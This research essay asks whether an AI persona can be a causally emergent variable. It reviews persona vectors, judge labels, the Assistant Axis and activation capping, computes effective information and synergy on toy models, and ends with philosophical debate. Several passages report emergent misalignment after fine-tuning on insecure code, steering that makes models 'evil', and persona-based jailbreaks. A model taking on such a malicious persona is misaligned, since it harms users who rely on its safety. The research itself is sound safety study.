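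All the measures described so far require a variable with defined values and a way to read its current value. Hoel's measures also require a way to set each value. Ideally, the microstate would determine the variable's value, the value would carry over from one turn of a conversation to the next, and every way of setting it to a given value would have the same effects. Besides directions, researchers have used labels that a judge gives to the model's output, and the instructions or training that install a character.

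### Labels from a judge

The judge is usually another language model. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) had GPT-4.1 score replies from 0 to 100 for each of 50 behaviours. Lu and colleagues instead used three labels, for replies that played a role fully, partly or not at all.

If a judge's score serves as the persona variable, its value depends on what the judge assesses. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black gave Llama 3.3 70B the personas of historical figures such as Darwin. On questions about facts such as name and birthplace, 100% of replies were in character with a prompt and 98.4% with fine-tuning on in-character answers. On open-ended questions about the character's worldview, the prompt scored 59 out of 100 and fine-tuning scored 87. Simple text features offer a partial check on a judge. *ContextEcho*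 (2026), a benchmark of persona drift in long coding sessions, found drift both in a judge's scores and in features such as hedging and response length.

A label supervenes on the text if the judge always gives the same answer to the same text. It doesn't supervene on the activations just before the reply begins, because random sampling can produce different replies from the same activations.

A label that a judge assigns to a reply can't be a cause of that reply, because it depends on words that already exist, and an experimenter can change it only by changing those words or the judge. Suppose a judge calls half of a model's replies sarcastic and half sincere. The label and the reply then share 1 bit of mutual information, because the reply determines the label. The figure would be the same for a program that produced random words, as long as the judge split its output evenly.

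A time lag avoids this problem because the label on one reply can predict the next reply without being computed from it. The earlier reply also stays in the conversation, so it can influence later replies. To rule out a shared instruction as the explanation, the experimenter should write the earlier reply, as in the example of the sarcastic chatbot.

Sturgeon and colleagues did something close to this. They took a false claim that the historical figure would have believed, inserted it as the model's own previous reply, and then challenged it. The models fine-tuned on in-character answers defended the claim only 14.2% of the time.

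In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed scripted conversations to Gemma 3 27B as though it had written the replies. After a conversation about the model's own consciousness, its accuracy on questions about that subject fell from 86.4% to 36.4%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. The script also included the user's messages, so the replies alone may not explain the change.

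### Directions for single traits

Anthropic's persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues described in 2025, start from a plain-language description of a trait. The method generates five instructions that encourage the trait, five that discourage it, and 20 questions for the model to answer under each. In the version that *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses, the model gives ten answers each time, which makes 5 × 20 × 10 = 1,000 answers on each side. The vector is a difference between two averages:

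*v* = average activations when the answers show the trait − average activations when they don't.

Projecting the current activations onto *v* gives the variable's value, a single number. Researchers change this value by adding a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model generates text.

According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen and colleagues extracted seven vectors, including ones for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors predicted how fine-tuning would shift a model's personality. Adding the evil vector made a model misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed the misbehaviour.

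*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) extended the method to 53 traits. In Qwen3-8B, 28 traits were weak by default and grew stronger with steering. Another 24, including resourcefulness and curiosity, were already so strong that adding the vector raised their scores by at most 10 points, so such variables have little room to increase. The researchers couldn't extract an evil vector from gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the evil examples, but a vector from a fine-tuned copy worked.

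Steering can have side effects. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, applied the original extraction method to three models. Subtracting the resulting vectors while the models generated text pushed sycophancy and hallucination scores below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89% in every case except steering against hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, where it fell to 40%.

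Adding the hallucination vector during fine-tuning is meant to stop the training from instilling that trait. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest steering still left the hallucination score at 77.3%, but it cut the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 72.3% to 4.4%. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened the model's refusals, so the steering may partly have undone that damage. Even so, the vector changed refusal far more than hallucination.

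Steering is worse at producing whole characters than personality traits. In Bas and Novak's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 90.8 for traits, slightly above prompting at 87.9, but only 51.4 for public figures such as Marie Curie, where prompting scored 89.1. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can amplify a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person.

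### Toxic personas and the default assistant

OpenAI's research on persona features began with emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o. The autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once.

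From 2.1 million features, the researchers selected the 1,000 whose activity on test questions rose most after fine-tuning on incorrect answers. They then steered with each one, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Ten features stood out because they could cause misalignment in the original model and suppress it in the fine-tuned ones. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is active on speech by morally questionable characters. Its activity increased when as little as 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. An internal variable can therefore reveal a change in a model before tests of its output do.

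Lu and colleagues looked for a direction in the models' activations that represents the default assistant persona. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, with 1,200 answers for each role. Their Assistant Axis is the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for the roles. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to give themselves human names or invent a past, and strong steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards it made them less likely to comply with jailbreaks that ask them to play a harmful character.

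### Setting a value exactly

Adding a fixed multiple of a vector doesn't set a persona variable to a chosen value. Suppose *v* has length 1 and two conversations have readings of 1 and 4. Adding 3*v* to both changes the readings to 4 and 7, so they still differ. To bring both to 5, the experimenter has to add 4*v* in one conversation and 1*v* in the other. For activations *h* with a reading of *h*·*v*, the rule for reaching a target *c* is

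new *h* = *h* + (*c* − *h*·*v*) × *v*.

Lu and colleagues used a one-sided version called activation capping, which raises any reading below a threshold to the threshold and leaves the others unchanged. They had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get useful effects, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. This reduced harmful responses to jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four capability benchmarks.

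A reading along a direction is computed from the activations, so it supervenes on them, but it leaves most of their variation unspecified. In ordinary chats, all the components that Lu and colleagues found for distinguishing personas together explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects the reply's topic and wording.

As a result, the same position on the axis can have different effects, just as the same total cholesterol level can. Lu and colleagues gave a model a role, recorded its position during one reply, and then made a harmful request in the next turn. Replies further from the assistant end tended to precede more harmful ones, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Although the position was measured before the harmful request, the role prompt stayed in the conversation and could have influenced both replies. The "angel" and "demon" roles were also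 about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

Conversely, different directions can have nearly the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that some changes to the activations may have little effect on later layers. Adding such a change to a steering vector produces a new vector with almost the same effect on the output. In one test, two methods of extracting a sentiment vector from Llama-3.1-8B gave partly opposite vectors (cosine similarity −0.54), but the outputs they produced differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Measuring the variable along each vector would give different values, and the output alone wouldn't show which was right. This test is weaker evidence than the mathematical argument, because two vectors that both had little effect would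 also pass it.

### From one turn to the next

The text of a conversation and the activations stored for earlier tokens both carry over between turns. It is less clear whether the model's position on the Assistant Axis also carries over. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. But their analysis used only the message as a predictor, so it doesn't show how much the previous position would add.

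Beckmann and Butlin ran two small experiments with Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation that gradually leads the model to claim that it is conscious. In one, they held the model near the assistant end of the axis only while it was writing. The readings during the user's messages hardly changed, so the axis doesn't seem to track the model's own persona during those messages.

In the other experiment, they left the text unchanged and edited the stored activations from the model's earlier replies, shifting them along the axis by about 15%. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original activations and a "language model" every time with the edited ones. The persona seems to persist at least partly through these stored activations, so a microscale that included only the current token's activations would omit much of what carries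 the persona forward.

### Instructions and training

Another option is to define the variable by what the experimenter did, such as instructing or fine-tuning the model to be Darwin. The values are then clear and easy to set. A system prompt is part of the text, so it supervenes on any microscale that includes the whole conversation. It also persists, but only because it is left in the context, so its value at one step perfectly predicts its value at the next even if the model has stopped following it.

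Installing a persona by training changes the model's weights, which creates a different system with its own transition matrix. Two models with different personas could process identical text, so an analyst couldn't tell from the text alone which persona was present. The persona can be a variable of a single system only if the analyst includes the weights in the microstate.

A character's effects also depend on how it was trained into the model. Sturgeon and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with Open Character Training, which trains a model on a written constitution for the character and on introspective answers in the character's voice. They tested false claims that the historical figure would have believed, using a probe that estimates from the activations whether the model represents a statement as true. On a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for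 true ones, ordinary fine-tuning raised the readings for these claims by 0.05 and Open Character Training by 0.124. When challenged, the models with Open Character Training defended such claims 62.3% of the time, compared with 14.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. A persona variable would therefore need a separate value for "Darwin" under each training method.

### One variable or several?

The evidence so far is against a single persona variable that means the same thing in every context. Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, to capture 70% of the variation among roles. They also say the assistant persona probably isn't just a linear direction and may lie partly in the weights. Wang and colleagues found that different features produced different kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors,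 and none of the ten features matched any fine-tuned model's full pattern of misbehaviour.

Characters also overlap. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 4B act as its usual assistant, role-play a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog, and write stories. At the three layers they studied, the assistant and the role-played characters shared 30, 44 and 24 features, while the assistant and the stories shared only 1, 7 and 4. A model playing the janitor therefore keeps some of the assistant's features, so "assistant" and "janitor" are not mutually exclusive.

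The meaning of a direction can also depend on the persona. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction in Gemma 3 27B that tracks how much the current persona favours a task. When the model is playing an evil character, steering towards higher preference makes it more evil. Lampinen and colleagues studied a direction that separates true answers from false ones. They found that its readings flipped back and forth as the model took each side of a scripted argument about whether language models are conscious, and that the same steering could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. A persona direction extracted from short, isolated answers could be unreliable in long conversations for the same reason, though these findings are not about persona directions.

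An analyst could use several numbers instead of one, but setting them all at once is difficult. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Even when steering could normally strengthen both traits in a pair, combining them sometimes left each more than 20 points below the score it reached alone.

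## Could a persona-level description carry more causal information than a micro-level one?

A persona-level description could, and probably would, carry more causal information for its size than a micro-level one, but so would many other coarse descriptions. It couldn't carry more bits than the full text of the conversation or any microscale tested with matching weights. Whether it carries information that no single part has depends on how the parts encode the persona and on what the analyst counts as a part.

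As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published the effective information (EI), CP or Psi of a persona variable inside a language model. In the closest studies, Riedl gave personas to agents but scored the group's error, and Pigozzi and Levin scored what two halves of a network's units jointly predict, with no variable for what the agent is like. The figures for the toy model below therefore come from the published formulas, not from experiments.

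### Two personas and eight states

Suppose a model has eight internal states. States 1 to 4 belong to a polite persona and states 5 to 8 to a sarcastic one. At each turn the model keeps its persona with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. It then moves at random to one of the four states of its current persona. This is Hoel's block system with a small chance of leaving the block.

If an experimenter sets all eight states equally often, the next state is equally likely to be any of the eight, so the effects have an entropy of 3 bits. Each row of the transition matrix has 2 bits of entropy from the random choice among four states and 0.469 bits from the possible switch. At the microscale,

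EI = 3 − 2.469 = 0.531 bits, and CP = 0.531 ÷ 3 = 0.177.

At the persona level, the effects have an entropy of 1 bit and each row has 0.469 bits, so

EI = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, and CP = 0.531 ÷ 1 = 0.531.

Moving from the micro level to the persona level brings no gain under the first version of Hoel's theory, but it triples the score under the second. The increase is even larger, from 0.091 to 0.64, when sufficiency and necessity replace determinism and degeneracy. The persona level is also closed, because someone who knows that the model is polite can't improve their forecast of the next persona by learning which of the four polite states it is in.

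The tie in EI depends on the two personas having the same number of states. In a real model, the default assistant may well cover far more internal states than any other character. Suppose the polite persona has six of the eight states and the sarcastic one has two, with the same chance of switching:

| Number of states | Microscale, equal weights | Persona, inherited weights | Persona, equal weights |
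|---|---|---|---|
| Four polite, four sarcastic | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Six polite, two sarcastic | 0.412 bits | 0.412 bits | 0.531 bits |

The persona now has 0.119 bits more EI than the microscale, although it is no more stable than before. The whole gain comes from testing the rarer persona more often. A study of a real model could easily report a gain of this kind, so it should also give the figure for matched weights.

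### Four ways to encode the same persona

Calculating Psi requires dividing the system into parts, so we represent each of the eight states with three binary variables. The persona's information about its own future is 0.531 bits under any encoding, but the variables' separate contributions depend on which encoding we use.

If the first bit is the persona and the other two are random, the first bit predicts the next persona as well as the persona itself does, so Psi is 0.531 − 0.531 = 0. If the persona is instead the parity of the three bits, as in the example from Rosas and colleagues, no single bit predicts the next persona, and Psi is 0.531.

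The persona could also be a majority vote, with the model polite when at least two of the bits are 0. Each bit agrees with the current persona three quarters of the time, so it agrees with the next one with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

That gives each bit 0.119 bits of information about the next persona, and Psi is 0.531 − 3 × 0.119 = 0.175.

In a final variant, all three bits are copies of the persona, so only the states 000 and 111 ever occur. Each bit predicts the next persona as well as the current persona does, so Psi is 0.531 − 3 × 0.531 = −1.06.

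| What encodes the persona | Sum of the single bits' information | Psi | Psi with full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 0.531 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Majority of three bits | 0.356 bits | 0.175 | 0.412 |
| Parity of three bits | 0 bits | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Three copies | 1.593 bits | −1.06 | 0 |

The last column applies Sas and colleagues' correction for redundancy that Psi subtracts more than once. The correction removes the negative score, but the three copies still don't count as emergent.

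A user who saw only the persona from turn to turn couldn't tell these four models apart, but their internal differences matter for safety. Riedl and Rosas observe that redundant information is robust, while synergy is fragile because it can fail when a single part does. If one of three copies fails, the other two still record the persona, whereas changing one bit of the parity flips the persona. A developer who wants a stable assistant would therefore prefer the encoding with the lowest Psi.

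Of the four, the majority vote most resembles the persona variables that researchers have extracted from real models, because a reading along a direction is a weighted sum of activations, many of which contribute a little. But real models have far more than three parts. Even five parts that each provided 0.119 bits would total 0.594 bits, enough to make Psi negative. A persona with two values can have at most 1 bit of information about its future, so with 1,000 parts, Psi can be positive only if the parts average less than 0.001 bits each.

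Sampling error alone could use up most of that. In 1,000 recorded steps, a part with two values and no connection to the persona will on average appear to have about 0.0007 bits of information about it. Over 1,000 such parts, that adds up to about 0.7 bits. We could therefore conclude very little from a negative Psi for a persona.

### When the state is the whole conversation

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) treats the text so far as the model's state. Until the text fills the context window (the maximum length the model can handle), each step only adds one token to the end, so deleting the last token recovers the previous state.

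With a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b, a text two tokens long has four possible states: aa, ab, ba and bb. The model only adds to the end of the text, so the next state always begins with the text the experimenter chose. The next state therefore identifies which of the four was chosen, and EI is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Randomness in the choice of the next token doesn't reduce EI, because no two of these texts can lead to the same next state.

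A set of *n* texts of equal length has log₂ *n* bits of effective information (EI), the maximum for *n* states. Grouping the texts leaves fewer states, which lowers the maximum. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry 16.6 bits, so a text of 1,000 tokens can carry about 16,600 bits, while sixteen personas can carry at most 4. Grouping can't increase EI relative to size either, because the texts already have the maximum EI for a set of their size.

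Once the context window is full, each new token replaces the oldest one, so the later text is no longer enough to recover the earlier text completely. But each step loses at most one token's worth of information. With a window of 100,000 tokens, that is one part in 100,000, which is also roughly the largest gain in CP that any grouping could achieve.

This rules out a gain for the persona, but it doesn't show that individual tokens have much influence on what the model does. A program that ignored its text and kept appending random letters would also have the maximum EI, because it too would preserve all the earlier text. Most people who ask whether the persona matters want to know about the model's next reply, not whether the old text is still there. The argument no longer applies if the next reply is the target, although with matched weights the full text still predicts that reply at least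 as well as the persona does.

The argument also doesn't apply to Psi, because Psi compares the persona with single parts. If the parts are the positions in the text, the result depends on how the persona arose. When an instruction contains either "polite" or "sarcastic" at a fixed position and the model obeys, that one word predicts the future persona as well as the current persona does, so Psi can't be positive. Psi is more likely to be positive for a persona that builds up gradually from many messages.

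Replacing the text with activations doesn't necessarily change the result. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) studies the map from prompts to hidden states, the vectors inside the network. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that this map is one-to-one under conditions that GPT-2 meets. If the microstate includes the exact activations stored for every token, it is therefore also a complete record of the text. Recovering the text from them can be difficult, but that doesn't lower the EI.

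### When the state is one layer's activations

A persona-level description is more likely to have higher EI than the microscale if the microscale records less. For example, if the microstate is one layer's activations rounded into bins, different texts may fall into the same microstate, which would lower the microscale's EI.

EI depends on the choice of activations as well as the rounding. The proof that different texts produce different hidden states covers only activations that some text produces. But individual network components can merge different vectors. Layer normalisation, for instance, rescales a vector, so two inputs that differ only in scale come out almost the same. An experimenter who fills a layer with random noise could therefore find much more convergence, and a lower EI, than one who uses activations from real conversations.

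The number of bins can decide the size of a gain in CP by itself. Suppose the model in the toy example has a single activation, which is negative when it is polite and positive when it is sarcastic. The sign persists with probability 0.9, and the rest of the value is random. Finer bins then add only noise:

| Number of bins | Microscale EI | Microscale CP | Persona CP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
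| 2 | 0.531 bits | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.531 bits | 0.177 | 0.531 | 0.354 |
| 32 | 0.531 bits | 0.106 | 0.531 | 0.425 |
| 1,024 | 0.531 bits | 0.053 | 0.531 | 0.478 |

If the activation copied itself at each step, finer bins would instead raise the microscale's EI, from 3 bits with 8 bins to 10 bits with 1,024. Keeping the number of bins fixed, as Marrow and colleagues suggest, works for following one network through training. It doesn't help with comparing levels, because no bin count makes a layer of activations fairly comparable to a list of sixteen personas.

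Sixteen personas can have at most 4 bits of EI, so they can have more than the layer only if the layer has less than 4 bits. A layer with 4,096 activations and two bins for each has a size of 4,096 bits, and nobody could sample more than a tiny fraction of its states. Its EI could still be small, because attention in a standard transformer layer reads earlier tokens' inputs to that layer, not their outputs from it. A change to the output of layer 40 at one token can therefore reach layer 40 at the next token only through the sampled token. With a vocabulary of 100,000, that route can carry at most 16.6 bits.

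The persona's influence would have to take the same route. A test that covered one layer and one token would probably find very little information at the persona level, even in a model that stayed in character throughout a conversation. A sensible microscale would need to include the activations stored for earlier tokens, because Beckmann and Butlin's experiment suggests that these carry at least part of the persona from turn to turn.

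*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* describes another obstacle, a requirement that the macro variable accurately predict the microstates. A persona variable would almost certainly fail it, because Lu and colleagues' persona components explained at most about a third of the variation in activations. But this requirement seems too strict for the purpose. A room's temperature is almost useless for locating any particular air particle, yet it is still a good variable for predicting what a thermostat will do.

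### The nearest measurements so far

Some published data allow EI to be calculated for behaviours that resemble persona traits. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied whether a language model that refuses, flatters or hallucinates in one reply tends to do it again in the next. They simulated 100 conversations for each model and dataset, using Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B, and arranged the questions so that each resembled the one before. They labelled the replies mostly by matching phrases and counted how often each behaviour persisted.

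Their averages over the three models form a two-state transition matrix for each dataset. Applying Hoel's formula, with equal weights on the two states, gives the last column:

| Behaviour and dataset | Stays present | Stays absent | EI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.27 bits |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.28 bits |
| Sycophancy, user suggests the right answer | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.08 bits |
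| Sycophancy, user suggests a wrong answer | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.02 bits |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.01 bits |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.01 bits |

Even refusal has only about half the EI of the toy persona, and hallucination has almost none. The model hallucinated 74% of the time after a reply with a hallucination and 62% of the time after a reply without one, so knowing the previous reply does very little to help predict the next.

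These figures are observational, and much of the persistence may come from similarity between consecutive questions. Two harmful questions in a row will often get two refusals, whether or not the first refusal affects the second. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the topics, most of the carryover disappeared. In another test, on Llama-3.1-8B, they compared replies to the same question after different previous replies. The refusal results correspond to only about 0.02 bits on SORRY-Bench and 0.004 bits on Do-Not-Answer. These values aren't directly comparable with the earlier figures, because the test used one model and a small selection of questions, but they suggest that a persona study that didn't control for topic could badly overestimate persistence.

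Simhi and colleagues also measured the angle between the average activations when a behaviour was present and when it was absent. The angle was between 34 and 67 degrees for refusal and between 6 and 14 degrees for hallucination. Behaviours with larger angles tended to persist more (rank correlation 0.78), but in the shuffled conversations the persistence faded while the angles stayed about the same. A researcher could therefore find a clear direction for a persona inside a model and still learn little about whether the persona carries over from one turn to the next.

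### How to make the comparison fair

A fair test would fix the microscale, the parts, the persona variable and the time step before anyone looked at the scores. Otherwise, a researcher could try several bin counts or sets of parts and report the one that favoured the persona.

The full state of a language model is too large to compute EI or CP on, so a researcher would need a simpler microscale. They could record the stored activations at the end of each turn, sort them into 256 clusters of similar states, and assign each cluster to one of sixteen personas. The persona would then supervene on the clusters, and the transition matrix between clusters would have 65,536 entries, which is large but possible to estimate.

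Random errors inflate estimates of mutual information, especially in a large table, so a study with too few conversations would be biased against the persona in any comparison of EI. With 100,000 recorded transitions, the inflation would be roughly 0.5 bits for 256 clusters but only about 0.002 bits for sixteen personas. With a million transitions, the inflation for the clusters would fall to about 0.05 bits. The researcher could estimate the inflation by repeating the calculation on shuffled data.

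To set a microstate, the experimenter could copy in stored activations from another conversation that belongs to the chosen cluster, while leaving the visible text alone. To set a persona, they would choose among its clusters. They should report the results for several sets of weights:

- equal weights on the clusters and, separately, equal weights on the personas, as Hoel recommends
- equal weights on the clusters, with each persona inheriting the total for its clusters
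- equal weights on the personas, divided among their clusters, with the same weights used at both levels
- the frequencies found in real conversations, at both levels

Only the first of these can show a gain in EI, while a gain in CP could appear in all four.

The researcher should compute Psi for several sets of parts, such as attention heads, the features of a sparse autoencoder, and the layer's activations after a random rotation. Requiring a positive score for every set would be unreasonable, because if the persona is a reading along a direction, some rotation makes that reading one of the parts, and Psi then can't be above zero. It would be fairer to give most weight to parts that are separate for some independent reason, such as attention heads, which the model computes separately.

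### Persistence and closure

A persona should last for more than one turn. In the toy model, the current persona provides 0.531 bits of information about the persona one turn later, but only 0.079 bits after five turns and 0.008 after ten. A persona with a 90% chance of staying in character at each turn is therefore much less stable than that figure suggests. Real personas may not fade in this way, since Simhi and colleagues found that behaviour two or three turns back still had some influence on the next reply. Measuring the longer intervals directly would be better than extrapolating from one turn.

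No instruction to adopt the persona should remain in the text during this test, because it could produce the persona again at every turn. The user's messages should also follow a fixed script. Otherwise a sarcastic reply might make the user hostile, which would prompt more sarcasm. That would be a real effect of the persona, but it would pass through the user rather than the model's own state.

The closure check tests whether the clusters help to predict the next persona once the current persona is known. Suppose the clusters provide 0.5 bits of information about the next persona, and the current persona provides 0.4 of those bits. The persona then captures 80% of the clusters' information about the next persona, and the remaining 0.1 bits measure how far the persona level is from closed.

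Lu and colleagues' results suggest that this gap would often be large. They simulated 100 conversations in each of four areas and found that the models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. Two models could start with the same persona reading and end with different ones because of the topic, which only the clusters would record.

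The researcher should also set the same persona in different ways, such as steering, copying activations and editing an earlier reply. Rosas and colleagues connect closure with practical control. It is easy to raise the temperature of a glass of water but almost impossible to set the momentum of one molecule. If a persona is closed in this sense, an operator can set it by any convenient method and get the same result.

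Méloux and colleagues' causal abstraction error would suit this part of the test, because one version of it randomly draws compatible low-level states for each setting of the high-level variables. A persona description gives probabilities, so the researcher would have to compare distributions of outcomes. If the description failed in 1% of cases, the researcher would need about 300 random interventions for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

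### Rival groupings

Comparisons should also include other groupings with the same number of groups and similar group sizes. Random groupings are the easiest to beat. In the toy model, there are 35 ways to divide the eight states into two groups of four. The persona grouping has a CP of 0.531. Another 16 groupings put three states of one persona with one of the other, and score 0.029. The remaining 18 mix the personas evenly and score 0. So a gain in CP isn't automatic, and beating random groupings would show that the persona captures something about how the model changes.

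Groupings by topic or style are much stronger rivals to the persona. Suppose a model's states also recorded which of two topics it was discussing, and the topic stayed the same with probability 0.95. A grouping by topic would score 0.714, well above the persona. A grouping by language, such as English or French, would probably score higher still, since most people don't change language halfway through a conversation. If these groupings scored higher than the persona, the persona might still be a useful description, but the researcher couldn't present its score as evidence that it is the model's natural level of description.

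The results that would favour the persona differ between measures. The last column gives a judgement of what a study would probably find, based on the toy model and the evidence above:

| Measure | Result that would favour the persona | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| EI | More bits than the clusters, with equal weights at each level | Possible if the default assistant covers most clusters, but the gain would disappear with matched weights |
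| CP | A gain with matched weights that is larger than the gains for topic, style and random groupings | A gain over the clusters and random groupings, but not over topic or language |
| Psi | A score above zero, and above the score for shuffled data, with attention heads as the parts | Negative, because many heads carry the same information |
| Corrected Psi | The same, and higher than the score for topic or style | Positive, but perhaps no higher than for the rivals |
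| Closure | The clusters add almost nothing to a forecast of the next persona, however the experimenter sets the current one | Approximately true within one topic, and false when the topic changes |

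## Would a higher score show that the persona is a cause?

A higher score would show, at most, that the persona gives a better explanation of some of what the model does. It wouldn't show that the persona has causal powers beyond those of the activations. Researchers can test whether the persona is a cause in the ordinary experimental sense without comparing levels. They can keep the prompt fixed, change the persona variable and see whether the replies change. Steering experiments do this, though steering often changes other things too.

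The comparison matters because of the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument, which Hoel cites. Suppose a model replies sarcastically, and we say its sarcastic persona caused the reply. The activations at that moment fixed both the persona and the probability of every possible next token, so there seems to be nothing left for the persona to cause.

### What the main authors would conclude

The first version of Hoel's theory reverses the exclusion argument. If the persona scores higher than the microscale, it has more causal power and excludes the microscale as a cause. In the toy model with six polite states and two sarcastic ones, the persona has more effective information, so the eight states would no longer count as causes, even though the whole gain comes from the weights. Hoel now calls it counterintuitive that a macroscale could exclude the microscale even when it grouped states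 with different effects.

In the second version, each scale contributes a share of the CP. With four polite and four sarcastic states, the eight states would contribute 0.177 of the persona level's CP of 0.531, and the coarser descriptions up to and including the persona would contribute the other 0.354. Hoel accepts that the persona level reduces to the states beneath it, but holds that the gain in CP does not. This view is more moderate, but it is odd to treat 0.354 as additional causation when both levels carry the same number of bits.

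In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel reject the relativist view that no level is privileged. They also reject the reductionist view that only the microscale causes anything, because it would mean that most of what science describes causes nothing. That would include a model's activations, which depend on voltages in computer chips. Jansma and Hoel also suggest that human freedom requires psychology to add significantly to the causal workings of the brain and body.

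Rosas and colleagues claim less, calling their framework "philosophically innocent" and saying that it is about predictive power. If Psi were positive, they would conclude that the persona predicts something that no single part predicts. This doesn't answer the exclusion argument, in which the alternative cause is all the activations together. But Rosas and colleagues also write of "irreducible causal power", which readers could easily take to mean more than prediction.

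Aaronson, who accepts higher-level causes but denies that they undermine reductionism, would probably be unimpressed. If someone asks why air travel in the United States has become so terrible, he expects a useful answer to mention politics or economics, not quarks. He sees no contradiction between the two levels, only many intervening mechanisms for scientists to work out. A sarcastic persona could be a cause in the same way.

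### Dewhurst's argument

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst argues that effective information measures how informative a causal explanation is, and doesn't by itself reveal new causal powers. He notes that Hoel's measure belongs to the interventionist tradition, in which one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. James Woodward, a leading interventionist, is mainly concerned with how scientists use causal claims, not with what causation ultimately is. So a high score indicates that interventions described at a certain level have reliable results. People excited by causal emergence usually want something stronger, such as mental states with causal powers beyond those of the brain states they depend on.

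Dewhurst then supposes, for the sake of argument, that interventionist causation does involve real powers. Even then, nobody can intervene on a macroscale alone. If an experimenter makes a model sarcastic by copying in activations from another conversation, they intervene on the persona and the activations at once. Philosophers call this a "fat-handed" intervention. Dewhurst argues that if the persona level had gained causal power, there would have to be a matching change at the microscale, which has undergone the same intervention. But regrouping the states doesn't change how the microscale behaves.

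Emergence can be ontological, meaning that something new exists or has new powers at the higher level, or epistemic, meaning only that the higher-level description predicts or explains better, given what we can know and calculate. Finally, Dewhurst classes Hoel's result as epistemic, because someone able to track every microstate could in principle make all the same predictions and interventions without the macroscale. In the published version of the argument, *Causal emergence from effective information* (2021), he concludes that this kind of emergence is less exciting than it first seems.

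Dewhurst's 2020 preprint is about the first version of the theory, but its argument applies equally to the second. The figures he gives for the seven-plus-one chain, 0.18 and 1, are in fact its CP scores.

The point about fat-handed interventions is weaker than the rest. Any change to the persona also changes the activations, but an experimenter can change the activations while keeping the persona fixed. In the toy model, swapping one polite state for another doesn't change the probabilities of the next persona, but swapping a polite state for a sarcastic one does. These swaps show which differences between microstates matter, which is a good reason to name the persona as the cause. They don't show that the persona contributes anything the activations lack, so Dewhurst's main conclusion stands.

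Dewhurst concedes that if causation is nothing more than informational relations of this kind, as the philosopher Holly Andersen has argued, Hoel may have found a weak sort of ontological emergence. He doesn't take a side on whether Andersen is right.

### Real patterns

Dewhurst thinks the idea of a real pattern is the best way to understand Hoel's result. Dennett (1991) introduced the idea in *Real Patterns* to explain in what sense beliefs exist. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which nobody can touch but which are useful for describing real forces.

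Dennett's main illustration is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, each black or white. Sending it dot by dot, which he calls a bit map, takes 900 bits. But if each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, the sender can briefly describe the pattern and then list any dots that break it. If a random 1% of the dots are wrong, an efficient list of exceptions takes about 73 bits. At 25% it takes about 730 bits, and at 50% it takes the full 900, so describing the pattern saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, even if nobody thinks of that description.

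By this standard, the toy persona with four states on each side is a real pattern. A full record of 100 turns takes 300 bits, at 3 bits per turn. Someone who knows that the persona usually persists could encode the same record in about 247 bits on average. Dennett also allows descriptions that leave out detail we don't care about, and a record of the persona alone would take about 47 bits.

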